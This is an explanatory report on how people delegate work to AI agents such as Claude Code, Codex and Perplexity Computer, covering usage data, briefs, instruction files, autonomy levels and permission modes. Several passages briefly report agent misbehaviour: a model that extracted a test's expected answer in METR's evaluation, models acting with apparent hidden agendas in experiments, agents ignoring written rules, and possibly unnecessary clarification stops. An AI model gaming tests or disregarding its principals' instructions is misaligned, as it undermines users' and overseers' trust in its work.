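Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Deploying and running software rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27 per cent. It uses these estimates to compare tasks over time and doesn't take the dollar amounts literally. Better models or a change in who was using the tool could explain the rise.

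The sample excludes automated runs, which have no user present and which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. The split therefore describes only people who were there to make decisions.

### Knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code

The same model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies only to the task at hand. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can specify the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner.

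Anthropic measured success in two main ways. For the looser measure, the model read the transcript and judged whether the user had at least partly achieved her goal. The stricter measure, verified success, required the model to judge that she had fully achieved it and also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
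|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and separate software workers from everyone else. A satisfied user may close the window without running a test or saying thank you, so the low figures for verified success don't mean that most sessions failed.

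Some summaries mix the two measures. Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, reports success rates of about 91 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for novices, but the first figure is for partial success and the second is for verified success. On either measure alone, the gap is much smaller, and most of it is between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. Experts' prompts did set off more actions, an average of 12 each, compared with five for novices.

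Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than the software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers' skills may transfer to directing an agent, but also that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

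The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, a weakness that the controls can't remove. If Claude misunderstands a clear request and the conversation becomes muddled, the user may look less expert and the session less successful. Anthropic was also using its own model to study its own product, and it couldn't see whether anybody used the finished code. It did check the classifications against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That supports the labels for types of work but not the expertise ratings. Expertise probably helps, but the study can't show by how much.

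### What experienced developers keep for themselves

Researchers outside the AI companies also found that people kept control of the planning. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. "Vibe coding" means trusting the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code. Of the 11 developers whose work involved designing something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan he had written. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never had the agent carry out more than six at a time.

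Nine of the 13, all working in their own fields, carefully reviewed every change. Three others were working in unfamiliar fields and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched what the agent was doing and tested the program. This is compatible with Claude making 80 per cent of the execution decisions, because a developer can let the agent choose how to write a function and still read it afterwards.

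In the survey, 28 people considered agents suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two considered them unsuitable. For work that needed business or domain knowledge, two considered them suitable and 15 unsuitable. For high-level planning, 13 considered them suitable and 23 unsuitable. Nobody thought agents could replace human decision-making.

Design is hard to delegate partly because it has no equivalent of a passing test. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Lalit Maganti, who spent weeks following AI's lead on design. The work felt productive at the time, but the designs did not hold up under scrutiny. Maganti's explanation is that code has a right answer, at least locally, because it compiles and passes its tests, whereas programmers still argue about design approaches that are decades old.

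Huang and colleagues recruited their survey participants through AI-related projects on GitHub, so most of them liked the tools. The study ran from August to October 2025, and newer models can handle some of the complex tasks that participants kept for themselves. Other reasons for keeping control don't depend on how capable the model is. For example, one participant reviewed the agent's code because he was responsible for whatever he delivered.

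### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles a user can take. They illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

| User's role | Who plans | How the research task goes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | She decides what to look up. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and helps with code. |
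| Collaborator | Both | She edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis. She can take over its work at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent, with her advice | The agent revises its plan after her comments and asks which topics to explore further. She can't edit its work directly. |
| Approver | The agent | The agent shows her the plan for information only. It asks for logins and for confirmation of the report's format. |
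| Observer | The agent | The agent delivers a finished report. She can read its log or switch it off. |

The "consultant" here is the user, whom the agent consults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, on which the AI is the consultant instead and acts only when a person calls on it.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. According to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), Parasuraman and colleagues then extended the scale to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

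Separating the functions is useful because people rarely want the same role throughout a task. The woman with the 40 receipts can be an observer while the agent reads the PDFs and a consultant when the agent can't tell which project a train ticket belongs to. When the claim is ready, she can be the operator and submit it to her client herself.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the model can do. A very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a simple, well-defined job can be left to a weak one. So a better model is not enough reason for a person to give up a role. They think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that people may start approving actions without reading them.

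### What does a good brief contain?

A user who hands over execution has to tell the agent what she wants. In One Useful Thing, Mollick points out that many professions already have documents for this. Software teams write requirements, film directors write shot lists, and the US Marines use an order with five parts: situation, mission, execution, administration and command. He finds that they work well as instructions for agents, because they answer much the same questions:

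- What is the goal, and why does it matter?
- What may the agent decide or do by itself?
- What does a finished job look like, and which outputs should it include?
- What should the agent show along the way?
- What must it check before it reports back?

People often leave out something important. In a lab study that Huang and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of prompts lacked key information. The consultant might write:

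> Turn the receipts in this folder into an expense sheet. Check the total against my card statement and don't change the originals.

This is a weak brief for someone who wants to bill one client, because it doesn't mention the client. Only 28 of the 40 receipts belong to that client's project, but the brief's check, that the total matches the statement, passes only if the sheet includes all 40. An agent that correctly left out the other 12 would find a discrepancy and might put them back.

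A stronger brief for the same job could be:

> I need to bill Harlow Engineering for my expenses on its warehouse project from July to September. The folder has 40 receipts, and some are for other work. My calendar file shows which days I spent on the project. Before you build anything, show me which receipts you plan to include. If you can't tell whether a receipt belongs, list it under "Unsure". Then make a new spreadsheet with the date, supplier, category, amount and receipt file name. Use Harlow's categories: travel, accommodation, meals and materials. Match each row to its own line on my card statement. The totals won't match, because the statement covers other work too. Don't add rows to make them match. If you can't read an amount on a receipt, mark the row and tell me where you got the figure. Don't change, move or delete the originals. Don't email anyone or submit the claim. When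 you finish, give me the total, the number of receipts and anything I should check myself.

The purpose at the start helps the agent handle cases the brief doesn't mention. If it finds a hotel refund, for instance, it can infer that the client shouldn't pay the refunded amount. The statement check now tests individual amounts, so it would still catch the £120 parking charge.

By the earlier figures, the consultant would need 80 minutes to do the job herself and 20 to instruct the agent and check its work. If the short brief succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it saves 28 minutes on average. If the longer brief takes ten more minutes to write but succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it saves an average of 42 minutes.

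A short request is fine when almost any good result will do. Mollick got a complete adventure game, including the art, from a one-paragraph request that left the story and puzzles to Claude Code. The agent can also help with the brief. One of Mollick's readers recommends having Claude Code interview the user with multiple-choice questions, which should reveal some omissions but may miss those the agent has no reason to suspect.

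No brief can cover everything. Economists who study contracts start from the same problem. The parties can't specify every contingency in advance, so they have to agree on who decides when something unexpected happens. In the consultant's brief, receipts the agent can't place go on the "Unsure" list for the consultant to decide.

### Standing instructions

Much of that brief will apply again next quarter. Programmers put recurring instructions in a text file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while Codex and many other agents read AGENTS.md. As of June 2026, Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md directly, but a CLAUDE.md file could import it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research that found such instruction files in 90.6 per cent of software projects with a configuration for agents.

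Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises keeping the CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines and making each rule concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly". If two rules conflict, Claude may follow either one. Anthropic suggests adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake twice. Its help pages advise deleting old rules every few months because outdated instructions are "worse than none".

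It is less clear whether these files improve results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked without a file, with the developers' file, or with one generated by an agent. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average and the generated files lowered it by 2 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 23 per cent, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19 per cent.

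The agents did respond to the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them find the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only what the agent can't learn from the project itself. But they measured success by whether the code passed tests, so they would have missed the benefit of rules about things like naming or style.

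Agents also ignore many written rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned 2,053 instructions from real projects into automatic checks and applied them to changes that agents had made in those projects. The agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3 per cent in none. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so agents could only follow them always or never, but most instructions with at least five relevant changes were also followed always or never. The exact percentages are doubtful because only 71 per cent of the checks in a sample the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly, and the errors could have made the results too high or too low. Still, a user can't assume that an agent will follow a rule just because it is in the file.

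Anthropic makes the same point about CLAUDE.md. Claude treats the file as context, so an instruction in it doesn't block any action. If the consultant needs to be sure the agent won't email her clients, she should remove its permission to send email. The file is better for preferences and for facts such as Harlow's four expense categories.

Giving a reason for a rule probably helps as well, though *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of the directives in one study of such files gave none. For example, an agent told "Leave the originals alone, because the tax office may ask for them" also has a reason not to move them to another folder.

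### Reviewing the plan

A plan lets the user find a misunderstanding before the agent does the work. Her role determines how she can respond to the plan. Feng and colleagues describe a collaborator who edits the plan herself, a consultant who comments on it and receives a new version, and an approver who can only read it.

A list of steps isn't enough, however. The consultant could have approved every step in the original plan for her receipts without noticing that the agent meant to include all 40. The stronger brief therefore includes a request for the list of receipts, which shows how the agent has understood the job. For a program, the equivalent might be a description of what each kind of user will be able to do. One developer in the study by Huang and colleagues read every plan the agent drafted to make sure each part was testable.

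Suppose reviewing the plan takes two minutes and catches a misunderstanding one time in ten. The review saves time on average if each misunderstanding it catches would have wasted more than 20 minutes. For the receipts, checking the wrong sheet would waste about 15 minutes, not counting any repairs, so the review would roughly break even. For a task that takes two hours to check, the review is clearly worthwhile.

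### Is it the same as managing people?

Mollick thinks delegating to agents is largely a matter of management. He bases this partly on a University of Pennsylvania class in which he gave students, most of them on an executive MBA programme, four days to create a start-up. Few had ever coded. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research and financial models. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature. He estimated in One Useful Thing that the students got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a whole semester. He credits their experience in defining a piece of work and recognising when a financial model or medical report was wrong. But every student had the new tools, and there was no comparison group without management experience, so it's unclear how much that experience contributed.

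*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) provides some evidence that leading AI agents and leading people take overlapping skills. In its experiment, people who led teams of AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well, and good leaders of both asked more questions. The 249 participants had to gather information that the researchers had divided among the team members, according to AEI's *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025). This tested how well they drew out what others knew, but not how well they could write a brief or check a finished product.

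Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different interests. The agent can be a lawyer, a builder or an employee. Two of the theory's problems also apply directly to AI agents, because the principal may not make her goal clear and watching the work takes time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that monitoring reduces the resulting losses but doesn't eliminate them.

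In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe another problem, one known from aviation and medicine. Senior people tend to overestimate what juniors know, so they give incomplete instructions, and the juniors hesitate to object. The researchers warn that AI agents may also be reluctant to challenge a request. If the consultant asked to bill one client for all 40 receipts, a bookkeeper who knew her business might ask why, but an agent might simply do it.

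An employee's interests can conflict with her manager's because she may want to leave early or protect her reputation. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents have no hidden agenda of that kind, although models have behaved as if they did in some controlled experiments. But training can reward the wrong behaviour, and an agent may then meet the stated target in a way nobody wanted, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer in METR's test. Because an agent has no salary or career at stake, the user can't offer it a bonus or threaten dismissal as a manager could, and has to rely on better instructions, narrower permissions and checks.

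If the consultant tells a bookkeeper in March that Harlow counts parking as travel, she can also expect him to remember it in June. Claude Code starts each session with an empty context window, so the correction lasts only if somebody records it. As of June 2026, Claude Code also saved its own notes by default and loaded up to 200 lines of them at the start of each session. But Claude chooses what to save, so the consultant would still have to check that the notes included the parking rule.

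Agents are much easier to manage than people when a user wants several attempts at the same task. Three runs of an agent may cost only a few dollars, while asking three employees to do the same seven-hour task and throwing away two of the results would be expensive and bad for morale. Extra runs are useful when the user can compare the results quickly, as with three layouts for a brochure. They are less useful for the expense sheet, because three agents with the same weak brief may all make the same mistake and bill Harlow for 40 receipts.

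Tomašev and colleagues point out that for critical work, the cost of monitoring an AI agent thoroughly may make a human better value, even if the agent itself is cheaper. An agent might prepare the consultant's tax return in minutes, but if she would then need a day to check it, she may do better to pay an accountant she trusts.

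## How much do people delegate in practice?

Most people who use AI products delegate little to agents, but a small group delegates a great deal. Nearly all the evidence comes from the usage records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

### Who uses Codex, and how heavily?

The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues compares people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. The first two rows of the table cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026 and include everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex. The last row covers one week and includes only Codex users. *Skills* are saved instructions for a recurring job.

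| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Share of Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The few people who adopt Codex use it heavily. On personal plans, fewer than one user in 100 used Codex, yet it produced about one token for every five from ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore got more than about 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. On business plans, the same calculation gives a ratio of about ten.

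Use is just as uneven within a profession. The average engineer on a business plan got 26.8 per cent of her tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9 and 17.6 per cent. The group figure is higher because people who get more tokens count for more in it. Suppose nine engineers get 1,000 tokens each from ChatGPT, and a tenth gets 70,000 from Codex. The average engineer's Codex share is then 10 per cent, and the group's is 89 per cent.

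Token counts measure how much text the model produced, and Virtualization Review (2026) points out that this isn't the same as how much work it completed. An agent that rewrites a faulty script four times produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time.

Using Codex doesn't always mean delegating, either. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns and 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns involved at least one external tool. A *turn* is one message from the user and everything the model does before it stops. So some people were just chatting with Codex, while many ChatGPT users had the model search the web or run code. The "under 1 per cent" figure probably understates how many people let a model do something for them, though a web search is a small thing to delegate.

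OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from, yet OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained their default for work in the first months after Codex's public release. In January 2026, engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, measured in tokens, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share in legal and recruiting reached about 20 per cent by early April and about 75 per cent within another month. During this period, the company was running training sessions and Codex was improving.

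Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption must depend on more than the model, since all three groups could use the same models. They mention access to files, management expectations and review processes. That seems right, but we can't tell from the comparison which of these factors matters most. People who choose to work at an AI company may also be unusually keen to hand work to AI.

#### Growth outside programming

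Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that non-developers' use of Codex grew 137-fold. Johnston and colleagues measure growth from August 2025, when few non-programmers used Codex, so a large multiple was easy to reach.

On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 per cent were knowledge workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Johnston and colleagues classify people by what they ask Codex to do. Adding up their categories gives a higher share of knowledge workers, about 30 per cent on personal plans and 26 per cent on business plans. The largest group of knowledge workers on personal plans was in education, mostly students and academics. Developers were still the majority on both kinds of plan.

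### How long are the tasks?

Johnston and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to read people's requests to Codex and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each one without AI. The sample was a random 0.1 per cent of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, so the estimates don't cover business users.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of Codex users in this sample who made at least one request that the model estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent. The share with at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI's May figure for requests of more than 30 minutes was 80.6 per cent.

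These percentages are shares of users, and a user is included after making just one long request in a month. Suppose every user sends 200 requests a month, and each request is equally likely to be a long one. If 25.6 per cent of users send at least one eight-hour request, only about one request in 680 would be that long. So a quarter of users could have tried to delegate a day's work even though nearly all requests are short.

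People have probably started asking for bigger things since December. The share would also rise if they sent more requests, but on the same assumptions, each user would have to send about 14 times as many to explain the whole increase.

The estimates are rough. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and compared its estimates with the average of the five fastest human times. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates can distinguish small problems from large ones, but may be far off for any particular request. Competitors solve such problems in one sitting, so the test doesn't show whether the model can identify tasks that take a full day.

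The model also estimated the size of the request, regardless of the result. So someone who asks Codex for a complete accounting system counts as having delegated a long task even if the system doesn't work.

The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over the main job and then send corrections. More people also reuse saved instructions, called skills. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4 per cent on 1 March to 26.6 per cent on 11 June. The consultant with the 40 receipts could turn her longer brief into a skill and reuse it each quarter.

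### How long does Claude Code work before it stops?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each turn lasted in interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn took about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. One turn in 1,000 lasted longer than that, so a programmer who gives Claude Code 40 instructions a day would see such a turn about once every 25 working days.

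After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests one reason is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and projects. Another is that users returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more limited work tasks.

How long a turn takes is only a loose guide to how much someone delegated. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that splits its work among subagents may finish a larger task in less time. A 45-second turn can also include several tool calls. In Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, which separated planning from execution, Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average.

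Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a newer figure from Anthropic in the same study. Their individual turns can still be short, because someone can spend a whole afternoon giving one small instruction after another.

### Why do auto-approval and interruptions rise together?

Claude Code users can turn on full auto-approval, which stops the agent asking before each action. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

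People can trust the agent more and still stop it more often. A user who approves every action can block a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the approval prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent to object.

That switch could explain most of the increase. Suppose, as an extreme case, that users never interrupt when they approve actions by hand, but interrupt a quarter of turns when actions are approved automatically. If auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent of their work, interruptions rise from 5 to 10 per cent of turns, even though users are no more watchful than before. Those figures are close to what Anthropic found.

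Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting, and the logs can't show whether they were watching during those turns.

Some of the difference may also come from differences between users rather than changes in their habits. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The study also predates auto mode becoming the default. At the time, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be due to people finding the setting they wanted.

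#### When Claude stops to ask

Claude also limits its own turns by asking questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 interruptions by users. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
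|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something technical it didn't know | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
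| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

A better brief might have prevented some of the interruptions in the first row and most of the requests for clarification. But the counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and the table doesn't include questions Claude should have asked but didn't.

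### Could people delegate more than they do?

Anthropic has three main reasons for thinking that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

The longest turns grew steadily through the autumn rather than jumping with each model release. This suggests that users were learning to use abilities the models already had.

Anthropic also cites data on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that staff had been underusing the earlier ones. The success rate also relies on Claude's judgment of which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

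The last reason is a comparison with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a person would take and the other measures how long the agent ran. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of that turn. A user who needs the agent to succeed more than half the time also has good reason to delegate shorter tasks.

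Many turns are probably short because the task is short, such as asking Claude to rename a variable, rather than because the user is withholding autonomy. The overhang is more plausible for some users, such as a programmer who still approves every file the agent reads, but the averages don't show how many such users there are or how much time they would save by delegating more.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the service that lets other companies build Claude into their own software. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude, again used as the classifier, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8 per cent)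 seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so these agents, too, mostly did work that somebody could test.

### What do people hand over in the office?

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorts 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May into 20 kinds of work. The largest, at 33.4 per cent, was business processes and operations, which includes merging updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets. The consultant's expense sheet would probably fall into this category. Content creation, such as slide decks and proposals, was next at 16.4 per cent. Software development made up 8.7 per cent, running software systems 7 per cent, and research and data analysis about 6 per cent each.

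Anthropic describes the two largest categories as "the work around the work", tasks that many jobs involve but that are rarely anyone's main responsibility. Its data can't really support this, because the classifier categorized the task, not the user's job. Reconciling a spreadsheet is a side task for an architect but may be a bookkeeper's main job. The largest category is also partly a catch-all, since the list had no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources.

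Anthropic's statement that more than 90 per cent of Cowork use is outside software development also depends on the choice of labels. It holds if running software systems is counted as a separate category. Software development and running software systems together make up almost 16 per cent of use.

The sample also cannot show how much anyone delegated. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the sample underrepresents busy hours and hides any growth in total use. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations, an average of about two each.

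#### Chat and Cowork compared with Claude Code

The June 2026 report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The report compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined, so it has no separate results for Cowork.

Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. Blog posts are the clearest example, with a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork and a single prompt from a person in Claude Code.

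Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, far more often. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used the smaller Sonnet models, a difference of 0.26 points remained, so it concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The users also differ, though. Someone who writes blog posts with a programming tool has probably delegated a lot before and may keep detailed instructions in a file. A typical chat user who switched to Claude Code might still need several rounds.

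Users and the model both seem to do more when the work is more valuable. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third, and had about one and a half times as many turns.

Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of their sessions. People who more often handed over whole tasks thought AI could do a larger share of their job. They may have come to think so by delegating, or delegated because they already thought so. Women handed over whole tasks 7.3 percentage points less often than men in similar occupations, but they made up only 12 per cent of the sample. The results describe regular Claude users rather than office workers in general, because roughly 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and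 Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions.

### The same person, with an agent and without one

Products are hard to compare because people send them different tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 10,000 pairs of sessions from Perplexity. In each pair, the same user sent practically the same opening request to Search, which answers questions, and to Computer, which is an agent.

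On these matched requests, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Yang's account of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* adds that Computer paused for the user in 38 per cent of sessions, mostly to request approval or ask an open question, while Search did so in 0.8 per cent. Users stopped the two about equally often, in 3.7 per cent of Computer sessions and 3.4 per cent of Search sessions. Yang takes this as a sign that people largely trust the agent to finish, but they may also have stopped watching, since few people would watch for 26 minutes.

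Most of these jobs did not involve the user's accounts, since only 7.9 per cent of Computer sessions used a connector or similar link to an outside service.

Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, a saving of 87 per cent. To get the 269 minutes, they estimated how long an experienced person with Search would need for each action that Computer had performed, apart from searching, rather than timing people doing the work. The 36 minutes match Computer's 26 minutes of work plus an assumed ten minutes of human oversight.

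A person might well have skipped some of those actions or found a shorter way to do the task, which would make the 269-minute estimate too high. Yang found that Computer would still be faster if people needed only about a seventh of the estimated time for each action, or if oversight took nearly four hours. A language model's estimate was close to the original, and 25 users the researchers interviewed reported larger savings.

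But the calculation assumes that the agent's work is good enough to use. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took about 27 per cent as long as producing it. At that rate, checking a 269-minute task takes 73 minutes, which raises the total time with the agent to 99 minutes and cuts the saving to 63 per cent. If the user also had to redo one task in four by hand, the average time would rise to 166 minutes and the saving would fall to 38 per cent, which is still worthwhile but less than half of what the study reports.

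Yang and colleagues measured quality by judging users' dissatisfaction from the tone of their next message. Users were dissatisfied with Computer 55 per cent less often per request than with Search. But a user who gives up may not send another message, and one who hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to complain.

About 23 per cent of requests to Computer included an activity that users had not attempted in Search, and people more often asked it for things outside their main occupation. If they would never have done a task by hand, the estimated time saving isn't time they got back.

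People who adopted Perplexity's Computer then used Search more than similar people who hadn't, so the agent added to their chatting instead of replacing it. At OpenAI, by contrast, Codex almost entirely replaced ChatGPT for work. The Perplexity data come from the first three months after Computer's launch, when most users were enthusiasts. The time savings apply only to tasks people had also tried in Search.

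### The latest count, and who is counting

At the end of September 2026, more than 35 million people used ChatGPT Work or Codex each week, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users overall, so about 3 per cent used the agents.

That is seven times the number of Codex users in early June, but the later count also includes users of ChatGPT Work. On a phone, ChatGPT Work is largely an existing ChatGPT tool, so some of the new agent users may be doing what they did before under a different name.

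A few people can use agents heavily while the median turn lasts 45 seconds, and even one person's use can show both patterns. Somebody who hands over a day's work on Monday and sends small corrections for the rest of the week adds one long task and hundreds of short turns to the logs. It is therefore hard to judge how much an agent does for its heaviest users from a typical turn, or what an ordinary request involves from a headline about eight-hour tasks.

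Constantin's main criticism of the Codex paper is that every number in it comes from OpenAI. All six authors worked for the company, two as contractors. Anthropic likewise studied its own products, mostly with its own model as the judge, and Yang and colleagues relied on Perplexity's records. Companies that charge for usage benefit from findings that people could safely delegate more, or that an agent saves 87 per cent of their time. The figures may still be accurate, and several of the reports list their weaknesses, but outsiders can't check the figures against the underlying data.

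Each company also has usage records only for its own products, so someone who uses Cowork at the office and Codex at home may look like a light user in both. The logs mostly end with the session, so they can't show whether the consultant sent her expense sheet to the client, spent an hour correcting it, or threw it away.

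## Does approving each action keep the user in control?

When Ethan Mollick gave Claude and ChatGPT the same job, only ChatGPT sent the email it had written, because of a permission he had given it earlier. In One Useful Thing, he advises people to have an agent ask before it acts until they trust it and understand its mistakes. Even then, he would still require approval for anything that "sends, spends, or deletes".

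A *permission prompt* lets the user approve or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. It keeps her in control only if she reads the request, understands what the action would do and is willing to refuse. People do this fairly often when the prompts are few and in plain language, but much less often when they face dozens of technical commands. Anthropic now has a second model review most of the risky actions by default, which leaves the user to set the limits and review the highest-stakes work.

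### What are the permission modes?

The harness can ask the user to approve each action, use a list of actions she has approved in advance, leave the decision to a classifier, or check almost nothing. Claude Code offers all four options. The table is based on Anthropic's *Permission modes* as of 24 November 2026.

| Mode | What Claude Code can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files; it asks before most edits, commands and network access |
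| Accept edits | Also edit files in the working folder, and run common commands that move, copy or delete them |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan; it normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan |
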